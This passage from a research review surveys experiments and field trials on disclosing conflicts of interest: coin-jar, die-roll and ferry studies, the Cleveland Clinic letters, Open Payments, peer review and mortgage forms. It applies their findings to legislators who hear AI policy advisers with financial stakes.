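Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, first reproduced the backfire, but it shrank or even reversed when the same people played repeatedly and could build reputations. Their earlier version, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (2006), suggests that the backfire may be an artefact of inexperienced subjects and matter less among professional auditors. But both versions also report that disclosure made it harder for advisers to build a reputation, possibly because good advice from someone with a known conflict could be either honest or tactical.

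Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, added a penalty. They paired 202 students, one as investor and one as adviser, for a single round. The investor received 100 points, worth $10, and decided how many to put into an asset whose value was a hidden number between 1 and 100. The investment doubled if the investor guessed the number to within 10 and halved otherwise. The adviser knew that the number lay between 26 and 50, so the unbiased suggestion was the midpoint, 38. The adviser's bonus rose with the investor's guess, but only if the investor invested something.

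In half the sessions, investors could commit 10 points to having the adviser fined 25 points if the investment lost money and the advice turned out to be more than 10 away from the true number, which was 32. The researchers measured bias as the distance between the advice and 38:

| Average bias | No penalty available | Penalty available |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict not disclosed | 20 | 20 |
| Conflict disclosed | 15 | 10 |

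Advisers were significantly less biased when disclosure was combined with a penalty than in the other three conditions. Investors' errors were also smaller, at 14 points compared with 22 or 23. Only 15% of the investors who knew about the conflict chose to pay for a fine, so the threat seems to have been enough to reduce bias. A penalty without disclosure had no effect, presumably because advisers expected that investors who didn't know about the conflict would not bother to punish them.

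In Sah's 2019 experiments, disclosure reduced bias in advice when advisers worked under a strong professional norm of putting the client or patient first, apparently by reminding them of the norm. If so, the same disclosure could make a salesperson feel free to give biased advice but discourage a doctor from doing so.

### Do the favourable results depend on plain lies?

Cain and Banker object that all three sets of experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, and feedback exposed the many advisers who went outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiments, an adviser who gave bad advice was certain to be penalized once the investor had asked for the penalty. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew that another option was clearly better for the recipient than the one they recommended,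 while the financial advisers could plausibly defend their advice. When Sah removed that difference, disclosure still helped under medical norms, but Cain and Banker say this shows only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying.

Cain and co-authors argue that most conflicted doctors believe what they tell their patients. Learning that a doctor has a consulting contract warns a patient of a possible bias, but it is a much weaker warning than learning that the doctor lied last time. Cain's reputation is at stake because he co-wrote the experiments that these studies challenge, but the argument can be checked against the designs.

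This objection is strongest against Koch and Schmidt. With a wider range, recipients could not have told a dishonest adviser from an unlucky one, so a bad reputation would have carried less information. The objection also limits what Sah's experiments can show about honest advisers with a bias.

This objection is weaker against Church and Kuang's experiment, because their fine did not depend on anyone proving a lie. The fine applied to advice that was wrong by more than a set amount. An adviser who suggested 45 was inside the permitted range and could have defended the figure, but would still have been liable to the fine because the true number was 32. Imposing the fine requires the truth to come out, but nobody has to know what the adviser believed.

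Church and Kuang's sessions without penalties raise a second difficulty for Cain and Banker. Nobody could punish a lie, and the pair never met again, yet disclosure did not make the advice worse. Average bias was 15 points with disclosure and 20 without, a difference that could be due to chance. This is probably because investors could decline to invest. When they knew about the conflict, 22% put nothing into the asset, which cost the adviser the bonus, whereas all of them invested when they did not know. Estimators in the coin-jar experiment had to make a guess no matter what they thought of the adviser. With only 54 pairs in these sessions, Church and Kuang could have missed a modest harmful effect, but the result suggests that advisers restrain themselves when the recipient can ignore them.

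Disclosure can also fail when biased advice requires an outright lie. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the exact number of dots, so every inflated figure was a lie, yet disclosure tripled the exaggeration. The advisers played only one round and faced no penalty. Disclosure seems to work better when someone can discover the error and penalize the adviser for it.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) tested the effect of reputation in a task so hard that advisers could always claim an honest mistake. Seventy-two subjects played 29 rounds with photographs of coin jars, whose value was difficult to judge. In each round, advisers estimated the values of two jars, A and B, and each client chose an adviser and then a jar. Advisers earned 75 cents for each client who chose them, plus 50 cents if that client took jar A. Clients later learned the value of the jar they had taken and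 a rough figure for the other, and rated their adviser from one to five stars. Future clients could see the average rating, and one extra star made them about 32% more likely to choose that adviser.

Advisers showed no bias towards jar A when the 50-cent bonus was secret. When clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B, a small bias given that the jars were worth nearly $18 on average. Ratings did not fall significantly, so clients seem not to have punished the bias.

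Reputation can therefore restrain advisers even when nobody can prove a lie, and disclosure can weaken that restraint. Deck and Tracy caution that the advisers in their experiment earned more from being chosen than from steering the client. Someone whose shares could gain millions in value has much more to gain from biased advice than from a good rating.

### Advisers who avoid the conflict

In most of these experiments, the researchers imposed the conflict on the adviser, but outside the laboratory people often choose whether to accept one. Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment gave 101 advisers that choice. They could earn $5 if the other person's guess was accurate, or take a riskier deal that paid $10 if the guess was at least 100 dots too high.

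Without disclosure, 63% of advisers took the deal that created a conflict. When they knew beforehand that they would have to disclose their choice, 33% did. Average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of recipients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned the deal down gave ethical reasons, and on average they earned about half as much as those who took it.

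A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict was 39% when nobody would know, 24% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. Everyone in the voluntary group who turned it down disclosed that. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, but the experimenters told recipients whenever an adviser had declined to disclose. A legislator reading a witness's biography may not notice that it leaves out a shareholding.

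Disclosure did not improve the behaviour of advisers who kept their conflict of interest. In the third experiment, they overstated the number of dots by 144 without disclosure and by 146 with compulsory disclosure. Advice improved on average because fewer advisers had a conflict.

These figures also help in judging why disclosure backfires. Advisers who expect their advice to be discounted have a reason to exaggerate, whether or not they chose the conflict. But the increase in exaggeration disappeared when advisers had chosen the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed to exaggerate only when they could not have avoided the conflict. The evidence is thin, since only 17 advisers in the second experiment and 14 in the third both kept the conflict and had to disclose it. Those who chose to keep it may also have been unusual.

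Cain warns that a disclosure rule can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it while keeping the conflict of interest, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. An AI policy adviser might hold shares through a fund that the form doesn't cover, or wait until the week after the hearing to accept a job offer.

### Which of these conditions AI forecasts meet

An estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is more like the coin jar than like Church and Kuang's asset. Experts defend very different figures, so if an adviser privately believes 5% and tells a committee 10%, no one can show that the figure is false. Lying under oath to a US congressional committee is a crime, but the threat of prosecution does not extend to a figure that other experts would defend. The estimate is also harder to check than a guess about the jars, because the experimenters could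 count the coins, whereas a 10% forecast may have been right even if no catastrophe follows.

Reputation is a weak check on such forecasts. Legislators may remember an adviser as impressive or alarmist, but they cannot rate accuracy the way clients did in Deck and Tracy's experiment. Professional norms are also weaker than in medicine, since advising on AI policy requires no licence that a board could withdraw. Many advisers feel a duty to the public, but an adviser who believes the public is in danger may see exaggeration as part of that duty, a possibility that experiments on greed cannot test.

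Legislators can ignore an adviser or call a different one, which helps because an adviser who wants another invitation has a reason to seem moderate. Cain expects disclosure to work best with experienced recipients who know how much to discount, such as managers in government agencies. But people acquire that skill by seeing how earlier advice turned out, and a committee that hears forecasts about the 2030s will wait years to see whether they were right.

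Other advice on AI is much easier to check. If an adviser predicts that 40% of new models will fail a safety test next year, or that compliance will cost a typical developer $2 million, the legislator can compare the forecast with the result within a year or two. For such claims, a committee could come close to the conditions in which disclosure improved advice, if someone keeps a record of the adviser's accuracy and a bad record has consequences for the adviser.

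Disclosure can prevent a conflict only if advisers expect it before they acquire the financial interest. A researcher offered equity from a testing company may refuse it if they would have to disclose it publicly at the next hearing. For an employee who received shares in an AI developer years ago, a new disclosure rule comes too late to prevent the conflict, though it could still prompt them to sell.

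## Laboratory experiments: how disclosure changes the person advised

In the coin-jar experiments, people who learned about an adviser's conflict of interest discounted the advice, but too little. In some later experiments, disclosure made people trust the advice less but follow it more often. In others, it made the adviser seem more expert or led people to reject good advice.

### Following advice that people distrust

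In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people chose between two lotteries in which a die roll decided the prize. In the first experiment, 240 members of the public took part in pairs at a research truck in Pittsburgh, one person advising and the other choosing. Lottery A offered a $20 Amazon voucher, two $5 gift cards and some snacks. Lottery B offered three $5 vouchers and some snacks. In a pretest without advisers, 98% of people preferred A. Choosers could see every prize, so they could tell that recommending B was bad advice.

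Advisers with a conflict of interest got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. Some had to write this on the advice form, and the rest had to keep it to themselves. The adviser then handed over the form and watched the chooser decide. When advisers recommended B, 81% of choosers took it if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 53% if the adviser had hidden it.

The choosers who read a disclosure trusted the advice less (2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4) and were less pleased with the lottery they had picked. But they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort at the thought of refusing. Sah and colleagues call this combination the burden of disclosure.

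The percentages leave out pairs in which the adviser honestly recommended A. This could distort the comparison if having to disclose changed advisers' willingness to recommend B, but it makes little difference here. Among all pairs with a conflict, the share choosing B rose from 42% to 76%.

People might give in only because a chocolate bar isn't worth an awkward moment. Sah and colleagues therefore raised the top prize to $50 and doubled the gap in value between the lotteries. In another experiment they hid one prize from the chooser, so that the adviser really did know more. The effect of disclosure survived both changes, and it also survived when choosers decided after the adviser had left:

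| Experiment | Followed bad advice, conflict hidden | Followed bad advice, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| One prize known only to the adviser | 64% | 87% |
| Adviser leaves before the choice | 15% | 59% |

Each row is based on only 48 to 76 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large and in the same direction in every comparison.

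### Reluctance to refuse and fear of accusing

Sah and colleagues attribute the die-roll results to what they call the panhandler effect. An adviser who discloses "I gain if you choose B" may seem to be asking for a favour, and, as with a beggar, people find it hard to refuse in person. Ordinary generosity explains the results less well, because choosers did not like the advisers more or think them more honest after a disclosure, and many stopped helping once the adviser could no longer see them.

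In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain describe another pressure that disclosure can create. A patient could decline to join a clinical trial for many reasons, but once the doctor has disclosed a fee for each patient who joins, declining can look like an accusation that the doctor is corrupt. The patient may join to avoid giving that impression. The die-roll experiments could not test this, because both people already knew the advice was self-serving.

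To separate the two pressures, the researchers asked people to imagine being patients while listening to a recording of a doctor. In one online experiment with 785 people, when the doctor disclosed that he would profit from the procedure he recommended, worry about seeming to accuse him rose from 2.3 to 2.7 on a five-point scale, while the wish to help him fell from 3.1 to 2.7. Telling participants that the law required the disclosure did not reduce the worry. In another experiment, with 485 university alumni, the doctor wanted more patients in a trial so that he could publish the results. The worry rose again, but the wish to help did not change. Participants reacted about equally whether the doctor's stake was small or large.

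In these imagined consultations, however, disclosure made no difference to people's willingness to follow the advice in one experiment and reduced it in the other two. The researchers suggest that people who only imagine a conversation underestimate how awkward a refusal would feel. That is plausible, but lower trust may really outweigh the pressure when people think their health is at stake.

The researchers then ran an experiment using real conversations with 253 passengers on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man working for the researchers offered passengers $5 to fill in a short survey. Afterwards, they could take the $5 or instead enter a lottery that paid between nothing and $10. The man earned 50 cents for each passenger who chose the lottery.

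When the adviser made no recommendation, 8% of participants chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he mentioned his bonus before recommending it, 42% did. Another group heard a warning that the lottery carried some risk, followed by the same recommendation, and 17% chose it. The extra sentence alone therefore does not explain the increase from 20% to 42%.

Nearly all of the increase came from women, whose compliance rose from 15% to 47%. Men's compliance was 32% without the disclosure and 29% with it, though only 21 men heard it. Both kinds of pressure rose by a statistically significant amount among women, but neither did across all passengers. The ferry study therefore gives stronger evidence that disclosure can increase compliance than about why it does so. The mistake was also small, since the lottery paid $4.72 on average, 28 cents less than the alternative.

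### Third-party disclosure and private reconsideration

If the pressure comes from the personal exchange, the same information should do less harm when someone else supplies it. In Sah and colleagues' third die-roll experiment, choosers learned of the conflict either from the adviser or from a note written by the experimenters. When the adviser disclosed it, 84% followed the bad advice, compared with 52% when the experimenters did. Trust was about equally low in both groups, so the difference came from pressure rather than from what people believed.

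However, the note did not protect choosers much. After reading it, 52% followed bad advice, compared with 53% in the first experiment, which had no disclosure. The comparison is rough because the prizes differed slightly between the experiments, but third-party disclosure seems to have removed the harm of personal disclosure without adding much benefit.

Choosers were also less likely to follow bad advice when they believed the adviser did not know about the disclosure. In a fourth experiment, 92% followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. When the experimenters disclosed it instead, 72% did so if told that the adviser knew about the disclosure, and 47% if told that the adviser did not. An adviser who doesn't know about the disclosure cannot take a refusal as an accusation or as a deliberate denial of a reward.

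Letting people reconsider in private also helped. In the fifth experiment, 88% of choosers who had read a disclosure took the worse lottery while the adviser watched. After the adviser left and the experimenters let them reconsider, the figure fell to 50%. None of the choosers who had followed an adviser with a hidden conflict changed their minds.

Choosing in private did not completely remove the burden. When the adviser left before any choice was made, disclosure still raised compliance from 15% to 59%. Choosers in this experiment knew, though, that the adviser would learn their choice within days, because advisers received a $5 voucher by email if the chooser picked B.

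### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

Disclosure can also increase trust. Surgeons tend to recommend surgery, and some admit this bias to their patients. University of Utah Health's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016) cites a survey in which 79% of male surgeons said they would choose surgery for their own early prostate cancer, while 92% of radiation oncologists said they would choose radiation.

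Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust and treatment*, analysed recorded consultations with 219 prostate cancer patients at four hospitals for US veterans. Of the 35 men whose surgeon disclosed a bias towards surgery, 25 (71%) chose surgery, compared with 47 (26%) of the other 184. Before the consultation, the two groups had not differed significantly in how much they wanted an operation.

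This comparison cannot show that the admission caused the difference. The surgeons chose when to mention their bias, and those who mentioned it also recommended surgery more forcefully. A surgeon may do both when a patient seems well suited to an operation. Or the admission may have led the surgeon to push harder, as it did the advisers in the coin-jar experiments. The researchers adjusted for cancer stage and other recorded facts but could not adjust for a surgeon's unrecorded reasons.

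In a randomized experiment, 447 men without prostate cancer watched an actor play a surgeon. Of those who saw him admit his bias, 74% chose surgery over radiation, compared with about 65% of the others. The men who saw the disclosure were more likely to think the surgeon was probably biased (66%, compared with 40% of the others), but they also rated his expertise more highly, which seems to explain their choice.

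The effect was about 10 percentage points in the experiment and 45 in the hospitals, so much of the hospital difference may have come from the surgeons' stronger recommendations. The actor also claimed expertise while disclosing his bias, by reminding viewers that as a surgeon he knew more about surgery than about radiation. The experiment shows that an admission of bias can persuade people, but it can't show that they choose worse as a result, because the treatments are about equally effective.

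In 2018, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson found a similar reaction to paid blog posts. Readers aged 18 to 24 saw a post about making small rooms look bigger, which praised an apartment-hunting website. Some also saw a line in large bold type saying that the website had paid the blogger. They thought the blogger more expert and were more inclined to take her advice than readers who saw no disclosure, and fewer than half of them could recall the disclosure afterwards. Asking readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure made the post less persuasive, but it was often still at least as persuasive as it was without a disclosure.

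Sah and Feiler conclude from this work that disclosure suggests expertise when people take it in while thinking about something else, but lowers trust when they stop to consider it. Three related experiments, reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, suggest why a vested interest is easy to overlook. The 320 participants read about a scientific claim and then about someone who disputed it. All three groups trusted the original scientist more when the critic lacked relevant expertise. The critic's vested interest affected only the student group, changing their belief in the claim but not their trust in the scientist.

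Advisers from AI companies often have real expertise. One who discloses shares earned over five years at a leading developer also tells the legislator about five years of experience. That experience is a good reason to believe the adviser about how the company tests its models, but a much weaker reason to believe them about whether the law should require those tests, since the answer may affect the value of the shares.

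### When good advice loses out

Disclosure can also make people too suspicious of good advice. In Sah and Feiler's first experiment on this, 374 people chose between two lotteries described as investment portfolios. The adviser always recommended the better one, and in the disclosure group also mentioned a $10 bonus for persuading the client to take it. Without disclosure, 93% followed the advice and 14% wanted a different adviser next time. With disclosure, 85% followed it and 33% wanted a different adviser.

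Uncertainty about the quality of the advice cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of clients who picked the worse portfolio rose from 4% to 13% even among those who could see every prize. Sah and Feiler argue that people take the adviser's interest as a sign of bad character, regardless of the quality of the advice, and they call the resulting loss of trust the disclosure penalty. The share who wanted to switch still rose from 27% to 50% in an experiment where the adviser volunteered the information, saying "I would like you to know" rather than "I am required to tell you".

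These experiments probably produced the opposite result from the die-roll experiments because the setting was different. Sah and Feiler's clients read the advice on a screen, with no adviser watching, so they felt little pressure to comply. A legislator may likewise discount good advice in written testimony, yet give in to bad advice from the same person when they meet face to face.

Disclosure worked better in their fourth experiment, where the adviser now earned the bonus only if the client chose the worse portfolio. When advisers recommended that portfolio, disclosure raised the share of clients who wanted to switch from 32% to 56%. When advisers recommended the better one, against their own interest, about 20% wanted to switch with or without disclosure. Disclosure therefore widened the gap in trust between good and bad advisers, as calibrated trust requires. It worked because clients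 could see which recommendation paid the adviser. Legislators often can't see this when an adviser owns shares in an AI developer.

The penalty shrank when clients learned that the adviser had no choice about the conflict. In a fifth experiment, advisers again recommended the better portfolio against their own interest. After a plain disclosure, 18% of clients wanted to switch, compared with 7% when the researchers explained that they had assigned the bonus themselves. An employee of an AI developer could offer a similar explanation, because such companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. But the employee would still have the same financial interest, so if the explanation led a legislator to stop discounting the advice, the legislator would be trusting advice that was just as biased as before.

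### Legislators, witnesses and trusted advisers

The participants in the face-to-face experiments were strangers, and they gave up a few dollars or less. Several features of a public hearing should make the burden of disclosure weaker for legislators than it was for these participants. The die-roll adviser's reward depended entirely on one person's choice, but a single legislator's vote rarely decides what a witness's shares are worth. Legislators usually vote long after the witness has left, and they are used to turning people down. They also tend to have more status than the witness. *Insinuation Anxiety* suggests that a difference in authority may be one reason women gave in to the man on the ferry and men did not.

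Higher stakes do not clearly protect a legislator. Sah and colleagues found no weaker effect with larger prizes, but a $50 voucher is still small, and they acknowledge that research on stakes in similar games has produced mixed results. Their experiments also did not explore choices that mainly affect other people. The choosers bore the loss themselves when they followed advice out of politeness. When a legislator accepts a poor definition to avoid offending an adviser, the public bears most of the harm, which could make it easier to give in.

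The experiments seem most relevant to an adviser the legislator knows well, such as a scientist who has briefed the office for years. The reward matters less here than the fear of giving offence, because rejecting the advice soon after the scientist discloses a shareholding could feel like an accusation and end a useful relationship. One study that *Insinuation Anxiety* cites found that dental patients chose more expensive treatment the longer they had known their dentist. But that study did not test disclosure, and the die-roll and ferry experiments all paired people who had just met. Sah and Feiler think a client who has known an adviser for a long time might either excuse the interest or feel betrayed by it. They also cite evidence that people trust their first adviser more when a second opinion costs more, as it does for a legislator who knows only one AI expert.

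Legislatures could adopt the tested fixes fairly easily. Committee staff could report a witness's interests before the hearing, much as the Cleveland Clinic later sent patients letters about their doctors' industry ties before appointments, and members could settle a bill's wording without the adviser in the room. Their decisions would not be fully private, because the adviser could learn from a recorded vote what a legislator decided, just as the advisers in Pittsburgh could from the emailed voucher.

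A third-party notice could still fail if nobody thinks about it. A line about shareholdings in a long witness biography is more like the line in the blog post than the handwritten statement in the die-roll experiments. Members who skim the biography may remember only that the witness worked at a famous AI company.

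## Trials with patients, clinicians, peer reviewers and borrowers

A legislature can avoid some of the pressure that personal disclosure creates by having someone else report an adviser's interests in writing. Hospitals, journals and government agencies have tested such notices on people who use expert advice in real life. Patients and peer reviewers mostly behaved as before, while many mortgage borrowers became so suspicious that they chose the worse loan.

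### The Cleveland Clinic letters

Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) report a field experiment in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*. It involved 1,903 patients at a large American teaching hospital in 2015 and 2016. Each had an appointment with a doctor who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. The hospital already sent appointment reminder letters, and the researchers added a disclosure of the doctor's financial ties to the letters of some randomly chosen patients. Some of these letters also explained the risks or benefits of such ties. Veeva's *Physician disclosures in the real world of conflicting interests*, a copy of the trial's registration, identifies the hospital as the Cleveland Clinic and lists five groups of patients.

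Patients who received the disclosure did not miss or cancel more appointments than other patients. Of the 1,276 who attended an eligible appointment, 867 (68%) answered a survey afterwards. Those who received the disclosure knew significantly more about their doctor's industry ties, so at least some of them had read it. But they trusted the doctor and the hospital about as much as the other patients did, and explaining the risks or the benefits made no significant difference.

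Every doctor in the trial had a substantial conflict of interest. If patients trusted these doctors too much before the letter arrived, they still did afterwards. Rose and colleagues conclude that letters can educate patients but that nobody should count on patients to use the information to correct for a doctor's bias.

The trial's results allow a more favourable view of disclosure. The researchers measured attendance, knowledge and trust, but not which treatments patients accepted. A patient might trust a doctor as much as before but question an expensive prescription more closely. Average trust could also hide a rise among some patients and a fall among others. The results do not directly support either possibility, but a survey about general trust would miss both.

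### Publishing every doctor's payments

Since September 2014 the US government has published the payments that drug and device companies make to doctors in the Open Payments database. For *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues surveyed a national sample of adults around the time of the first release and again two years later. They analysed the answers of 1,388 people who named the same doctor both times.

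Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already had laws that made such payments public, so the national release gave people there less new information. The researchers subtracted the change in trust in these three states from the change in the other 47, which removes any trend that affected the whole country equally.

On a scale from 5 to 25, people's trust in their own doctor had averaged 20.5. It fell by 0.56 points (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.79), or 2.7%, relative to the three comparison states. Trust in the medical profession started lower, at about 15.4, and fell by 0.35 points.

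Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had taken industry money, so the decline can't have come mainly from patients looking up their doctors. Kanter and colleagues suspect that news coverage caused it, because the coverage focused on a minority of doctors who received very large payments. The median payment for all of 2015 was $201.

About 65% of respondents saw a doctor who had received payments, and the rest saw one who had not. Hardly anyone knew which kind of doctor they had, so the researchers infer that unpaid doctors lost trust too. They did not measure trust in unpaid doctors separately, but patients who knew their doctor was unpaid scored 1.56 points higher on trust than patients who didn't know whether theirs was paid. That comparison includes a few dozen people at most, and patients who already trust a doctor may be quicker to believe that the doctor takes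 no money.

The estimate of the overall decline also relies on a comparison group of only 144 respondents in three states, and anything else that affected trust in those states between 2014 and 2016 would distort it. The decline was similar when the researchers compared Minnesota only with other Midwestern states (0.61 points), but smaller and not statistically significant in the Northeast (0.44 points).

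The national survey does not necessarily contradict the Cleveland trial, because a trial of 867 patients could easily miss a 2.7% drop in trust. But if both results are right, they are discouraging, because disclosure should reduce trust only in doctors who have conflicts. A letter telling patients about their own doctor's conflict did not noticeably reduce their trust, while publicity about doctors in general slightly reduced trust in doctors with and without conflicts.

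A public record also helps only people who can find what is in it. McCartney, Metsis and colleagues (2023), in *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, recruited 13 British health professionals who advise the public, such as officials, heads of professional societies, guideline authors and doctors who write for newspapers. They compiled each professional's interests from public sources and had that person check the list. They then asked each volunteer to look for one professional's declarations and suggested spending about ten minutes on the search.

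Of the 297 volunteers who agreed to search, 169 reported finding something. Only 61 of those found a link to usable information, and 5 found everything on the list, even though the researchers marked generously. Most of the volunteers worked or were training in health care, so the public would probably do worse.

The volunteers did respond to conflicts when they didn't have to search for them. In short written scenarios about a doctor recommending an operation, they trusted the doctor less as the doctor's financial interests grew, and least when they discovered an interest the doctor had not declared. McCartney and colleagues asked about imaginary doctors, though, whereas the Cleveland patients judged doctors they had met.

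### Clinicians who read about a drug trial

Doctors and nurses who read medical research are trained to look for bias, and in several experiments they discounted research when they learned of a conflict. In 2004 Sara Schroter and colleagues gave 900 readers of the *British Medical Journal* an article with one of three statements about its authors: that they had no competing interests, that they had received research funding, or that they were employees of a company or might own its stock. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* (Lippert, Callaham and Lo, 2011) reports that readers rated the article significantly less important, relevant, valid and believable when its authors were employees or possible shareholders than when they had nothing to declare.

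*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011) reports a much larger reaction in a small experiment. Fifty staff at a hospital in the southwestern United States, 20 of them physicians, read about a trial of Serovux, an invented antidepressant for children. Everyone read the same account of the methods and results. In one version, a professor with public funding and no industry income had written the paper with colleagues. In the other, the professor received about $100,000 a year from the manufacturer, and a medical writer not listed as an author had written the paper.

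Readers scored the account out of 35 for how truthful, accurate, credible, honest and sincere it was. The average was 24.2 without the conflict and 14.7 with it, a drop of about 39%. Lacasse and Leo put the typical difference at 11 points, or 31% of the scale. The odds that a reader would recommend the drug for a child were about a sixth as large with the conflict (an odds ratio of 0.16, where 1 would mean no difference), but with so few people the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.88. None of the ten physicians who read about the conflict would recommend the drug.

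These figures exaggerate what an ordinary disclosure of shares or fees would do. Ghostwriting is a deception as well as a sign of company influence, so readers had good reason to doubt a professor who put his name on someone else's paper. *Knowledge of undisclosed corporate authorship (“ghostwriting”) reduces the perceived credibility*, a follow-up with experienced nurses, found that ghostwriting was enough to lower the ratings. The 2011 version also described the conflict before the results and used almost 90 more words to do it, whereas journals usually put a short statement at the end. Lacasse and Leo disclose that they belong to Healthy Skepticism, a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion.

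The experiment shows that readers carried their doubts about the professor over to the data. Ratings of accuracy fell about as much as ratings of honesty, although nothing in either version suggested that the results were wrong. The invented study was equally good in both versions, so the experiment cannot show whether clinicians would discount a careful study less than a careless one. Discounting both equally would lower trust without making it better calibrated.

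Clinicians also become suspicious of positive results. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) describes a randomized trial in which Dutch psychiatrists read about a fictional study. They rated it 0.81 points less credible when the treatment had worked than when it had not. Psychiatrists with industry ties marked down the positive result about as much as the others. On average they agreed strongly (8 out of 10) that a drug company can influence the results of a study. This habit protects readers from inflated claims, but it also leads them to discount accurate reports that a treatment works.

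### Peer reviewers

Peer reviewers are experts who judge papers before a journal accepts them, so they resemble legislative staff who vet testimony more than ordinary readers do. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, studied 838 reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading journal in its field. The trial covered 1,480 real manuscripts over more than three and a half years.

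Reviewers at this journal don't learn who wrote a paper and normally don't see the authors' disclosures. During the trial, software sent the disclosures to some reviewers of each paper and withheld them from others, so the researchers could compare two opinions of the same work. Reviewers rated each paper's overall desirability for publication from 1 to 5. For the 888 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average ratings were:

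| Papers | Reviewer saw the disclosures | Reviewer did not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Authors reported a conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Authors reported no conflict | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

Disclosure made no significant difference to reviewers' ratings. If anything, reviewers rated papers with a conflict of interest slightly higher when they knew about it. In earlier research, editors of the journal typically said that a difference of 0.4 points would change their decision about a paper, and the trial's confidence intervals rule out a drop that large.

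In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received disclosures remembered seeing them, so most had not simply overlooked them. Reviewers said conflicts of interest were important, and they strongly believed they could correct for an author's bias once they knew about it. But when the researchers asked what score they would have given with the opposite information, their answers averaged 2.67, while their actual scores averaged 2.69. Among 221 reviewers who answered a further question, 81% said the disclosure had not affected their written comments at all.

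An earlier survey at the same journal had suggested this gap between reviewers' attitudes and their actions. Most of the 218 reviewers who answered Lippert and colleagues said they would read a paper more carefully and find it less credible if its lead author had financial ties to the drug's maker. But between 46% and 64%, depending on the kind of tie, said their recommendation would stay the same. Reviewers with industry ties were also less likely to think that any fee from a drug company, however small, would probably bias an author (33%, compared with 67% of reviewers without such ties).

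Reviewers may have been right to leave their scores unchanged. Many of the disclosed interests were mild. More of the papers with a conflict reported government money (27%) than commercial money (22%), and few people would mark down a study for having public funding. Reviewers of these papers averaged only 2.1 when asked whether the authors had significant conflicts of interest, on a scale where 1 meant strong disagreement. The difference was also close to zero (0.03 points) for papers with commercial funding, although John and colleagues warn that the trial was not designed to compare sources of funding. Reviewers also had the whole manuscript, and if they could judge the methods directly, they had less need to guess at the authors' motives.

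That defence holds only if a careful reader can see the bias in the paper, which is doubtful. John and colleagues cite research in which industry-funded trials favoured the sponsor more often, even after allowing for study quality. Dunn, Coiera and colleagues (2016), in *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, likewise conclude that the standard tools for spotting flawed studies don't fully account for this bias. A company can choose a weak comparison drug, or leave an unwelcome trial unpublished, without making a mistake that a reviewer would notice. Reviewers also miss plain mistakes. In one test that Lippert and colleagues describe, they caught on average three of the nine major errors that researchers had planted in a paper.

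Nobody had told the reviewers what to do about a conflict of interest. According to John and colleagues, a reviewer could recommend rejection, scrutinize the methods more closely or consult another expert, but the profession hasn't agreed on what reviewers should do. They suggest that editors bring in a specialist in research methods, or an extra reviewer, when a conflict is serious.

### Mortgage borrowers

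In finance, the best evidence of harm from disclosure comes from a proposal that the US government tested on consumers. Mortgage brokers arrange loans from lenders. A lender may pay the broker extra for a loan at an above-market interest rate, and the broker can keep the payment or use it to reduce the borrower's up-front costs. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed requiring brokers to disclose this payment. The proposal did not require a similar disclosure from banks that lend directly, although they can earn just as much from the same loan.

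Suppose a broker and a bank offer the same loan and each charges the borrower $1,500 up front. If a lender pays the broker $2,500, the broker's form shows a charge of $4,000 with $2,500 taken off, while the bank's form shows only $1,500. If the lender instead pays the broker $3,000 and the borrower owes $1,000, the broker's loan is $500 cheaper than the bank's. But the largest number on the broker's form is still $4,000, so a hurried borrower may choose the bank.

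Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, tested whether borrowers would make this mistake. Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, report interviews with just over 500 people, nearly all of whom had recently taken out a mortgage. Each person compared two invented loans and said which was cheaper and which they would choose. The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 103 or 104. Three groups saw different versions of the disclosure on the broker's loan, and two saw the same forms without it. When the broker's loan was cheaper, the share who chose it was:

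| Form | Without the disclosure | With the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| HUD's original proposal | 94% | 65% |
| Revised layout | 85% | 70% |
| Revised layout, FTC's wording | 85% | 60% |

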